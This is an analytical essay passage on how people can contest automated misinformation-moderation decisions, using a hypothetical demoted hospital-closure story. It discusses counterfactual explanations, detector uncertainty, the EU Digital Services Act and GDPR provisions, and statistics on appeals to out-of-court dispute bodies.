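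How much a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision depends on what was wrong with the decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. A discrimination lawsuit challenged the use of personality tests to screen him out of low-skilled service jobs. He has hardly any case unless he can show that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he must also show that his condition lowered the result and had no bearing on how well he would do the job. A newspaper would be in a similar position if it learned that a published corrections policy would have kept its story in people's feeds. It would still have to show that small papers often lack such a policy for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

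For some features, showing that a decision depended on them is enough to contest it. Huang and Grote think an applicant may have sufficient grounds if she can show that she would have got the interview had she been white. This is compatible with what Freiesleben and colleagues proved, because they set aside ethical grounds such as discrimination and ask only whether a decision was mistaken.

A model can also apply a generally sound pattern to someone it doesn't fit. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, which often causes too much iron. The counterfactual shows him the pattern, which helps if he knows enough medicine to see why it doesn't apply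 to him. The editor would have an easier time, because if she learned that the headline's tone had caused the decision, she could answer that people in the town are alarmed because they are losing their hospital.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the error only if the bank happened to give her a counterfactual about that ratio. Showing her the record and letting her correct it would be simpler. A platform might likewise have confused the newspaper with a hoax site of a similar name, and the editor could spot the mistake immediately if she saw the information the platform had used.

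### Why the choice of counterfactual matters

A flagged post usually has many true counterfactuals. The hospital post might have passed with a calmer headline, or with the words "a spokesman said on Tuesday" in its opening sentence. If the platform reported only the missing attribution, its explanation would be true but would leave out what the editor needed to contest the decision. The detector would seem to be enforcing good journalism, when it might be rewarding the habits of a news agency, as the detectors in Verma's audit did.

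Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection. Requiring operators to report the smallest change that reverses the verdict would not prevent it, because there is no agreed way to measure how similar two inputs are. Their example is Kenji, a job applicant who would have succeeded either with one more year of experience or if he were white. Even if the extra year counts as the smaller change, they argue, he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. The relevant questions are whether the applicable rules forbid using the feature and whether the verdict depends on it robustly enough to justify a review. Reporting the main reason for a decision would not be enough either, since race can change the verdict without being the main reason.

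Operators would also struggle to report every relevant counterfactual. A job applicant might still be rejected if only her race or only her sex were changed, but get an interview if both were. Even if each feature that should not count has only one alternative value, *k* such features give 2^*k* − 1 combinations of changes to test. That is 7 for tone, dialect and publisher, and 1,023 for ten features.

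### Letting the affected person choose the tests

Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people test a limited number of counterfactuals themselves. This would prevent the operator from choosing only convenient ones, and people could draw on facts that the operator doesn't have. Behm, for example, knew about his condition and had reports from earlier jobs. Limiting the number of tests protects personal data and makes the model harder to copy. On a platform, it would also limit what people trying to evade detection could learn.

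Suppose the platform lets the editor run five tests on her demoted story.

| Version of the post | Verdict | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | Demote | The verdict is repeatable |
| The same article under a calm headline | Leave up | The headline's wording was decisive |
| The original under a national daily's name | Demote | The publisher's name was not decisive |
| The original with the health authority's announcement added | Demote | Adding evidence did not change the verdict |
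| A calm but false report that the hospital will stay open | Leave up | A false claim can pass in calm wording |

Together, these results are strong evidence that the detector never assessed whether the hospital is closing. They don't prove that it is closing, but they are ample reason for a person to check.

The repeat test is especially important if the detector is a language model. Operators can save money by submitting many posts in one prompt, but Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found that the verdict on each item then depends partly on the others. They divided 2,000 items into random batches of 25, then reshuffled the items into new batches and compared the decisions. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion weights changed 11% to 22% of their decisions on harmful comments and student answers, and four models with 14 to 32 billion weights changed 6% to 15%. On star ratings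 for reviews, an easier task, the smaller models changed only 3% to 4%. None of the tasks involved misinformation, but a detector run this way could demote the hospital post because of other posts in the same batch. The editor couldn't reproduce that decision unless the platform had kept the whole batch.

Huang and Grote concede that people may not know what to test. They compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows her habits but not which ones matter. They suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could help people choose tests and use the results. A press association could employ such case workers to help small newspapers. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

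### Six things a platform should show

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision and find three kinds. A person can prove that the model received wrong information about her, bring new evidence that outweighs what the model used, or show that equally good models disagree about her case. Their account and Huang and Grote's suggest that a platform should tell the author of a restricted post:

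1. which claim it judged false;
2. which rule it applied, and which exceptions it considered;
3. what evidence it used, including its information about the post and the publisher;
4. whether the verdict depended on features that should not count, such as tone, dialect or publisher;
5. how near the score was to the threshold, and how often such verdicts are wrong;
6. how it checked that the explanation is faithful to the detector.

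An explanation must identify the statement the platform doubts and the rule it applied. An article about a hospital closure may contain thirty statements, and the editor can't send the right document without knowing which one is in doubt. She needs to know the rule because a false claim, a misleading headline and an account's past conduct call for different defences. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several AI models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and asked them to cite the rules behind their verdicts. Two models cited more similar rules when they agreed on a verdict (a correlation of 0.82 in how often they cited each rule) than when they disagreed (0.58). When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first more often cited the definition of rudeness and the second more often cited the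 exceptions to it. The study covered harms such as threats and pornography, and the cited rules may not have produced the verdicts. Still, an author who knows only the verdict can't tell whether to dispute the definition or claim an exception.

The evidence gives the editor a chance to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle that beliefs should be based on all the available evidence, so a platform that learns of the health authority's announcement should no longer stand by a verdict reached without it. By contrast, dependence on tone or dialect is usually only enough to trigger a review, for the reasons given above.

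A score of 0.91 is 0.06 above the threshold, which means little unless the editor knows how often flags with similar scores are wrong. The table shows one way the hypothetical platform's 28,800 flags might divide.

| Score | Flagged posts | True posts among them | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.85 to 0.92 | 12,000 | 10,200 | 85% |
| 0.92 to 0.97 | 9,000 | 6,300 | 70% |
| Above 0.97 | 7,800 | 3,300 | 42% |

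If the editor knew that 85% of flags in her range were wrong, she would have strong grounds for a review before she sent any evidence. She could also complain about the threshold, which is a matter of justification. The platform could estimate these error rates by having people check a random sample of flagged posts, with a separate count for small newspapers.

A decision can be uncertain even when its score is far from the threshold. Xie and Alanwar describe a student answer that one model marked correct with a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone, but only partly correct with a rounded probability of 1.00 when it graded the answer in one of the batches. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that some moderation models' confidence poorly predicts which comments people disagree about. A post can therefore score far above the threshold even when human reviewers would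 disagree about it.

Retraining the detector gives another measure of uncertainty. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier of toxic language 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a reference model. Across their experiments, about 30% of texts received conflicting verdicts from equally good versions. A text counted if even one version disagreed with the rest, and several of the collections were designed to be difficult, so this figure overstates how often two versions would disagree on ordinary posts. But the rate was 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones, so chance affected verdicts on some subjects more than others. The editor could not find these conflicts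 by testing the deployed detector alone, because finding them requires comparing several versions.

Freiesleben and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from such disagreement. If a share *m* of equally good models would flag a post, the probability that a model drawn at random from them is wrong about it is at least

min(*m*, 1 − *m*)

Suppose that 13 of 20 retrained detectors flag the hospital post and 7 don't. At least 7 of them are wrong, whether or not the post should be flagged, so the chance that the platform deployed a wrong one is at least 35%, unless it has good reason to think its own version is better than the rest. "Wrong" here means unwarranted by the information that the models received. All 20 could agree and still be mistaken about the hospital if they had learned from the same publisher labels.

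Unless the explanation has been checked for faithfulness to the detector, the editor could spend her appeal refuting a reason that played no part in the score. She needs to know which tests the explanation passed and whether the platform ran them on the version of the detector that scored her post.

### The list applied to four posts

An explanation of the decision on the hospital post cannot both name a claim and be faithful to the detector. Its detector reads only the text and gives the whole post one score, so it never singles out a claim. The platform could ask a language model to name one afterwards, but the result would not reflect what the detector did. To explain the decision honestly, the platform would have to admit that it acted on a prediction from the wording, assessed no particular claim and had no evidence about the hospital. That admission would help the editor a great deal,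 because it would show that the platform had no evidence against the health authority's announcement. When a platform can't name a claim or any evidence, it should start a review itself instead of waiting for the author to find a flaw.

For satire, the rule matters more than the evidence. Suppose a satirical site reports that the county will replace the hospital with a car park for hospital visitors. The claim is false, and its author would agree. Her case depends on whether the platform exempts satire and whether it considered the exemption. Tone and publisher should count here because they help readers recognise a joke, although neither has any bearing on whether a hospital is closing. The features a detector should ignore therefore depend on the rule. If someone removes the site's name and passes the article off as news, the verdict on that copy may also differ.

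Next, suppose that a website on a list of unreliable publishers correctly reports the recall of a child's car seat. The platform demotes the report, and a test shows that it would have left the same text up under a newspaper's name. Using the publisher's record isn't entirely unreasonable, because it is evidence when nothing else is available. If 60% of the site's stories are false, the odds that this one is false are 1.5 to 1. But suppose the safety regulator has published a recall notice, and that such a notice is 50 times as likely to exist if the report is true as if it is false. The odds that the report is false then fall to

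1.5 / 50 = 0.03 to 1

which is a probability of about 3%. A publisher's record can help the platform decide what to check first, but it should count for little once there is good evidence about the claim.

The platform might instead have reduced the reach of everything the site posts, as Meta does for a period with accounts that repeatedly share false content. Proof of the recall won't lift that penalty, because the platform hasn't judged the recall story. The site would have to contest its own rating, perhaps on the grounds that it has changed owners since it was listed, and it can't know to do so unless the platform tells it which rule applied.

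The accepted answer to a scientific question can change. Suppose a doctor posts in March that a new virus spreads through the air, and the platform removes the post because the health agency's guidance says otherwise. In November the agency changes its guidance to agree with the doctor. If the platform's rule forbids contradicting official guidance, the platform applied it correctly in March, whether or not the rule was a good one. If the rule forbids false claims, the platform misjudged the claim, though its decision may have been reasonable on the evidence it had. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise distinguish what the available information warrants from what is true.

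To contest the removal in March, the doctor would need to know that the platform had relied on the agency's guidance, and whether it considered her claim disproved or merely unsupported. She could then send an outbreak study that the agency had not considered. In November she could send the new guidance. The list should therefore also require platforms to date their evidence and say what would make them reopen a decision. Error rates need dates too, since the removal would count as correct under the March fact-checks but as a mistake under the November ones. A detector trained on the March labels could also keep flagging the claim after the agency accepted it.

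### Whether the model's reasons matter

Evidence about the claim settled both the hospital case and the recall case. One could object that nothing else should matter. The platform should restore the hospital story if the hospital is closing and keep it demoted if not, whether the detector's reasons for flagging it seemed good or it only reacted to the headline. Evidence about the claim is just as useful against a fully opaque model, and it gives evaders no information about the detector. Freiesleben and colleagues partly support the objection, since they consider overruling evidence a stronger ground for reversal than anything the usual explanation methods can provide.

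But the editor still needs to know the claim, the rule and the platform's evidence before she can send the right document. The objection applies only to information about the detector, and even there it is weaker when evidence is hard to get. If the newspaper had learned of the closure from a confidential source, it would have no announcement to send. Proof that the detector had reacted only to the headline might then be the newspaper's best argument for a review.

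Checking claims one at a time also can't reveal selective enforcement. Suppose two groups of users each post 1,000 false stories, and the detector flags 900 from the first group, whose members write in a regional dialect, and 300 from the second. All 1,200 flagged stories are false, so every appeal based on evidence about the claim should fail. Yet the platform is three times as likely to restrict a false story if it comes from the first group.

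Some evidence suggests that enforcement is uneven. Majumdar and colleagues selected 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had labelled. Human annotators judged that 34.6% of them broke the rules. In a separate sample of labelled posts, they judged that 16.3% did not break them. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, and the results don't show that Bluesky favoured any group. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic content on Facebook, cites research indicating that political conservatives, transgender users and African-American users experience moderation more often than others. These differences could reflect unfair treatment or differences in how often people break the rules. One way to tell is a counterfactual test, which changes only the dialect or the publisher of a post and checks whether the detector's decision changes.

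It is less clear what selective enforcement entitles an individual to. Huang and Grote would let a job applicant contest a rejection that depended on race. Someone whose false story was demoted because of her dialect was also treated unequally, but restoring the story would put a falsehood back in front of readers. It would usually be better to demote the other group's false stories too and repair the detector. Auditors can press for that more effectively than one author can in an appeal. When the story is true, the editor has reason to want both kinds of information. The health authority's announcement should get the hospital report restored, but unless the platform also learns that its detector reacted to the headline, it will probably demote her next alarming story too.

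## What users are told and what happens when they appeal

If the newspaper is in the EU, Articles 14, 17, 20 and 21 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) entitle its editor to published rules, a notice giving reasons for the demotion, a way to complain to the platform and a review by an outside body. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts some fully automated decisions. None of these five articles requires the platform to explain how the detector arrived at 0.91.

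### Published rules and a statement of reasons

Before any dispute begins, Article 14 requires platforms to describe in their terms, in plain language, the restrictions they impose on users' content and the tools they use for moderation, including algorithms and human review. Platforms must also enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for rights such as media freedom. The editor could learn from these terms that the platform uses a detector to demote posts, but not that it had demoted hers.

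For that she needs Article 17. If a platform removes, blocks or demotes a post, cuts off payments for it or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement must cover:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
- the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, including whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative;
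- any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision;
- the law or the term that the platform applied, and why it thinks the post breaks it;
- how the user can seek redress.

A platform must therefore disclose that a machine was involved, but it doesn't have to explain what the machine did. It can also have a machine write the statement of reasons. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of legal commentary on the DSA, finds nothing in Article 17 against this and expects the largest platforms to do it.

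EU law doesn't require platforms to send a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which mostly means spam. Husovec notes that war propaganda usually falls outside this exception because it isn't commercial. Even most propagandists are therefore entitled to reasons, so the EU has already rejected the broadest argument for secrecy, that giving reasons helps manipulators.

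The editor is less certain to get a statement, even though Article 17 lists demotion. The duty to provide one applies only if the platform acts because a post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A false report about a hospital is rarely illegal, so the duty would usually depend on the terms. Meta has described demoting "borderline" content that doesn't break its rules, and a platform could argue that it doesn't have to provide a statement in such cases.

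Husovec raises another difficulty with Article 17, which covers restrictions on "specific items of information". In his view, a platform that feeds a blacklist into its recommender system must give each affected user an explanation, but one that adjusts the system to rank violent content lower need only make a general disclosure to the public. A misinformation detector fits both descriptions, because the platform adopted it to reduce a whole category of content but it scores posts one by one. Since the platform acted on the hospital story's own score, Article 17 seems better read as requiring an individual explanation. Husovec expects that regulators and judges will have to draw the line.

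Warning labels may not trigger the duty to give reasons. Husovec thinks a label arguably doesn't restrict a post's visibility unless the platform also hides or blurs the post. When he looked at the Commission's public database of statements, only Facebook seemed to treat labels as restrictions. A platform might therefore label the hospital story false without having to tell the newspaper why.

Article 24 bars personal data from the statements in that database, so although researchers can count the stated reasons, they will often be unable to find the post and check whether the reason fits. The entries on automation are also doubtful, since those from Facebook and Instagram contradict the companies' own reports.

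### A notice the law might accept

A hypothetical notice about the hospital story could cover every item in Article 17 and still be short:

> We are showing your post of 3 March lower in feeds throughout the EU for 14 days. We found the post on our own initiative using automated systems, which also made this decision. They rated its text as likely to contain false information, which section 4 of our misinformation policy prohibits. You can complain to us within six months, take the dispute to a certified dispute settlement body, or go to court.

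This is much better than "Your content goes against our Community Standards", the wording of a mock notice in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). But it falls far short of the six things the editor would need to contest the decision.

| What the editor needs | What Article 17 requires | What this notice gives her |
|---|---|---|
| The claim the platform judged false | Reasons why the post breaks the rule, but no named claim | Nothing |
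| The rule and the exceptions considered | The rule | The rule |
| The evidence | The facts and circumstances relied on | That the systems rated the text |
| Whether tone, dialect or publisher affected the verdict | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| How near the score was to the threshold, and how often such verdicts are wrong | Nothing for an individual post | Nothing |
| How the platform checked that the explanation is faithful | Nothing | Nothing |

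The editor might argue that the notice is unlawfully vague, because Article 17(4) requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The platform could answer that its detector can't single out a claim. That reading would let operators of more opaque detectors explain less.

Her best reply is the next sentence of the same paragraph, which requires that the information reasonably allow her to use her rights of redress effectively. She can't do that without knowing which claim to defend. A platform that chose a detector that can't identify the claim should arguably have to find it another way, such as by having a person read the post. This seems the better interpretation, since the purpose of the statement of reasons is to make an appeal possible. But even if a court accepted it, the editor would gain the right to know the claim and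 the evidence, not how much "shock and fury" contributed to the score.

### Complaining to the platform

Under Article 20, the editor has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The period starts on the day the platform informs her of the decision. If it never does, the deadline can't pass, but she probably won't complain because she won't know she can.

The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if her complaint gives it sufficient grounds to consider that the post doesn't break the law or the platform's terms. The health authority's announcement could meet this test. Because the test concerns the post rather than the detector, proof that the story would have passed under a calmer headline probably couldn't meet it on its own, although the platform must also handle complaints diligently and without discrimination.

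The platform must give a reasoned answer, and qualified staff must supervise the decision, which may not be made "solely on the basis of automated means". The DSA thus allows a machine to make the first decision alone and requires human involvement only when a user complains. Even then, a 2024 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, argues that the wording leaves room for staff to oversee the process without examining every case. If staff oversaw a second model trained on the same publisher labels as the first, the editor's complaint could fail for the same reason the platform demoted her story.

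The analysis mentions that having a human review every complaint could take an enormous amount of labour. According to the European Commission's press release *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in two years, or about 226,000 a day. At the two and a half minutes per claim that Si and colleagues measured, reviewing a day's complaints would take roughly 1,200 people working eight hours each. That time doesn't include finding the evidence, and many complaints in less common languages would need specialists. Still, human review of every complaint seems affordable for an industry of this size.

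### When the GDPR might require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts that need such a decision and decisions that a law authorises. All three require safeguards, which for consent and contracts include the chance to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

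On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines do not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system could be an Article 22 decision, notably if it can have serious consequences for individuals. That passage concerns the people shown the content rather than its author. The draft of September 2025 addressed authors more directly. As Mondaq's *The Digital Services Act and the GDPR* summarises it, removing content or suspending an account may be a solely automated decision under Article 22. If so, the platform needs either a human in the loop or one of the exceptions, with its safeguards.

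The draft also warned that even a small error rate can affect tens of thousands of users on very large platforms. EDRi (2025), a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft's attention to the error rates of machine-learning moderation.

The editor would have trouble using Article 22 of the GDPR. Losing readers for one story may not be significant enough, although losing an account that provides someone's income clearly would be. The newspaper company also couldn't invoke the GDPR, which protects individuals, though a freelance reporter who had posted the story under her own name might try. If she succeeded, a person would make the decision, but she wouldn't get an explanation of how the detector reached its result. Article 15 comes closer to providing one, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. This could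 tell her more than a DSA statement of reasons, but only if the demotion counts as such a decision.

### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to any certified settlement body that covers it, free or for a nominal fee. The body must be independent of platforms and users, and normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless she manifestly acted in bad faith. The platform must engage with the body in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the result. The user can go to court at any stage.

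Nine such bodies now exist. One of the busiest, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The Oversight Board's trust gave it a founding grant, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Part of its money therefore came indirectly from Meta, whose decisions it reviews.

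The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and then decides whether the platform followed its own policies. It doesn't inspect the detector. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without judging the post.

The Centre began accepting disputes about demoted posts only in March 2026. It could now take a dispute over the hospital story, but its decisions have taken 65 days on average. A decision that took that long would come well after the 14-day demotion in the hypothetical notice had ended, and possibly after any public meeting about the closure.

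Users can sometimes get a result earlier. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, compare the first reports of five settlement bodies and describe a step in which the body forwards the user's explanation to the platform before ruling. At User Rights, a body in Berlin, 35.8% of completed cases ended there because the platform corrected itself. The share was above half at one platform and about 2% at another. For the newspaper this might be the most valuable part of the whole procedure, since it puts the health authority's announcement in front of the platform at the start. (Several of the study's authors work for User Rights and the rest for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success.)

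### How often users win

Published success rates for appeals range from 30% to 88%, mostly because they measure different things. The Commission reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions, 30% of those that users appealed internally. It also reports that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

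Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. In the rest it reviewed the content, disagreeing with the platform in 1,714 cases and agreeing in 1,193.

| Who decided | Cases counted | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---:|
| Platforms | 165 million internal appeals | 30% |
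| Outside bodies | Closed disputes about three platforms, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| The Centre | 2,907 disputes in which it reviewed the content | 59% |
| The Centre | All 10,285 decisions, including defaults | 88% |
| User Rights | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72% |
| User Rights | All concluded proceedings | 84% |

The Centre rightly reports its 59% rate of disagreement with platforms separately from the defaults. If platforms had sent the content in all 7,378 defaults, users would have won 17% of the Centre's decisions if the platforms had been right every time, and 88% if they had been wrong every time. Nobody knows where in that range the true figure lies. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts, and in the few suspension cases the Centre could review, it disagreed with the platform only 35% of the time.

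User Rights has the same difficulty. Eder and colleagues report that it decided 66% of the relevant cases about restricted content on the grounds that information was missing, nearly always in the user's favor.

Platforms give several reasons for sending the Centre nothing. The Centre says some cannot find the post that led to a suspension, even when the user has supplied the details the platforms agreed were necessary. YouTube objected in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data, as Black Belt News Network reported. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first cases. Real legal or technical obstacles may therefore explain some of the missing content.

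### Why the figures say little about false news

Users appeal only a tiny share of moderation decisions, and the ones they appeal aren't a random sample. According to Infocom, a Greek trade publication, platforms reported more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 alone. If the other half-years since the law took effect were similar, users appealed about one decision in 220. The 30% reversal rate therefore can't be extended to decisions that weren't appealed, and the 50 million reversals are at best a minimum for the number of mistakes.

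Organised groups also shape the Centre's results. Three organisations in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium had collected suspected hate speech that platforms had left up, and they submitted more than 1,000 of the 2,907 disputes the Centre reviewed. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 68% of these disputes. This is good evidence that the organisations can recognise violations, but not that platforms get 68% of such decisions wrong.

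Misinformation is one of the five policy areas that users challenge most often at the Centre, yet it accounts for few of the published rulings on removed posts.

| Misinformation disputes in which the Centre reviewed the content | Disagreed with the platform | Agreed with the platform |
|---|---:|---:|
| The platform left the post up | 96 | 214 |
| The platform removed the post | 0 | 12 |

The second row is partly an interpretation. The Centre's chart shows 12 cases with a single outcome. They are at the bottom of a list ordered by rate of disagreement, which implies that the Centre agreed with the platform in all of them.

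In one year, the Centre reviewed 12 removals that resemble the hospital case, out of 2,907 disputes. That is far too few to estimate how often platforms wrongly remove true stories. Even if platforms were wrong in 20% of such disputes, there would be a 7% chance of finding no mistakes in 12. The table doesn't include demoted posts.

The 214 posts that the Centre agreed to leave up weren't necessarily true. The Centre checks whether platforms followed their own policies, which often allow falsehoods. Meta, for example, removes them only in narrow circumstances. An unsuccessful complaint can therefore mean that the post was accurate, that it was false but permitted, or that it was hard to prove false.

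One of the Centre's cases does show the value of human review. International Media Support, a Danish organisation that supports journalism, complained about a TikTok video of a newsreader describing Russian missile launches. Someone had used AI to replace the newsreader's voice and match the lips to the new audio. The Centre found that the video misused a trusted news source to mislead people about a matter of public importance, and that it broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April 2026.

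### Rulings that platforms can ignore

That outcome is common. The Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions to platforms in the three organisations' cases but knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. It doesn't get consistent information about the rest.

User Rights tracks results more closely, and they vary greatly by company. According to Eder and colleagues, the final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. This measure includes cases in which User Rights sided with the platform and no action was needed. The rate at which users got what they wanted was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. For someone deciding whether to make an outside appeal, the platform involved seems to matter more than the overall success rate.

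Hughes (2026), the Centre's chief executive, defends the system in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. He argues that non-binding decisions still push platforms to reconsider, and that many decisions taken together reveal recurring faults that regulators can pursue. The DSA lists carrying out such decisions among the measures the largest platforms can take to reduce risks to society. Hughes has also been careful not to overstate the evidence and, as Courthouse News reported, stopped short of calling platforms systematically non-compliant.

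His argument about patterns is sound for hate speech, where the Centre has more than 1,400 reviewed decisions on posts left up. Looking for patterns could eventually work for misinformation too, and might then reveal selective enforcement that no individual appeal can. Eder and colleagues add that platforms could use well-reasoned decisions to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems. Default decisions can't be used this way because they contain no judgement about the post.

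American critics call the DSA a censorship law. The Commission denies this, and Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* presents the 50 million reversals as support for its denial. The Commission also points out that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than acting on reports of illegal content. Both facts count against the claim that the DSA mainly orders platforms to delete speech, but they don't rule out that platforms have tightened their own rules under legal pressure. Electron Libre's *DSA strengthening platform moderation* interprets the Commission's data as evidence that automatic moderation has become stricter because of the law. That isn't established either, because separating the law's effect from better technology or new company policies would require comparing similar posts with and without the DSA.

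Another criticism is that the law is too demanding. The duty to give reasons applies to every hosting service, including very small businesses, and Husovec warns that a broad reading of "visibility" could seriously strain platforms' product development. He has some sympathy for matching users' rights to the severity of the restriction, with elaborate procedures when users lose accounts or income and lighter ones for labels. A 14-day demotion would rank low on most such scales, but if a newspaper reports that residents have one week left to object to a hospital closure, demoting the story could do as much damage as removing it.
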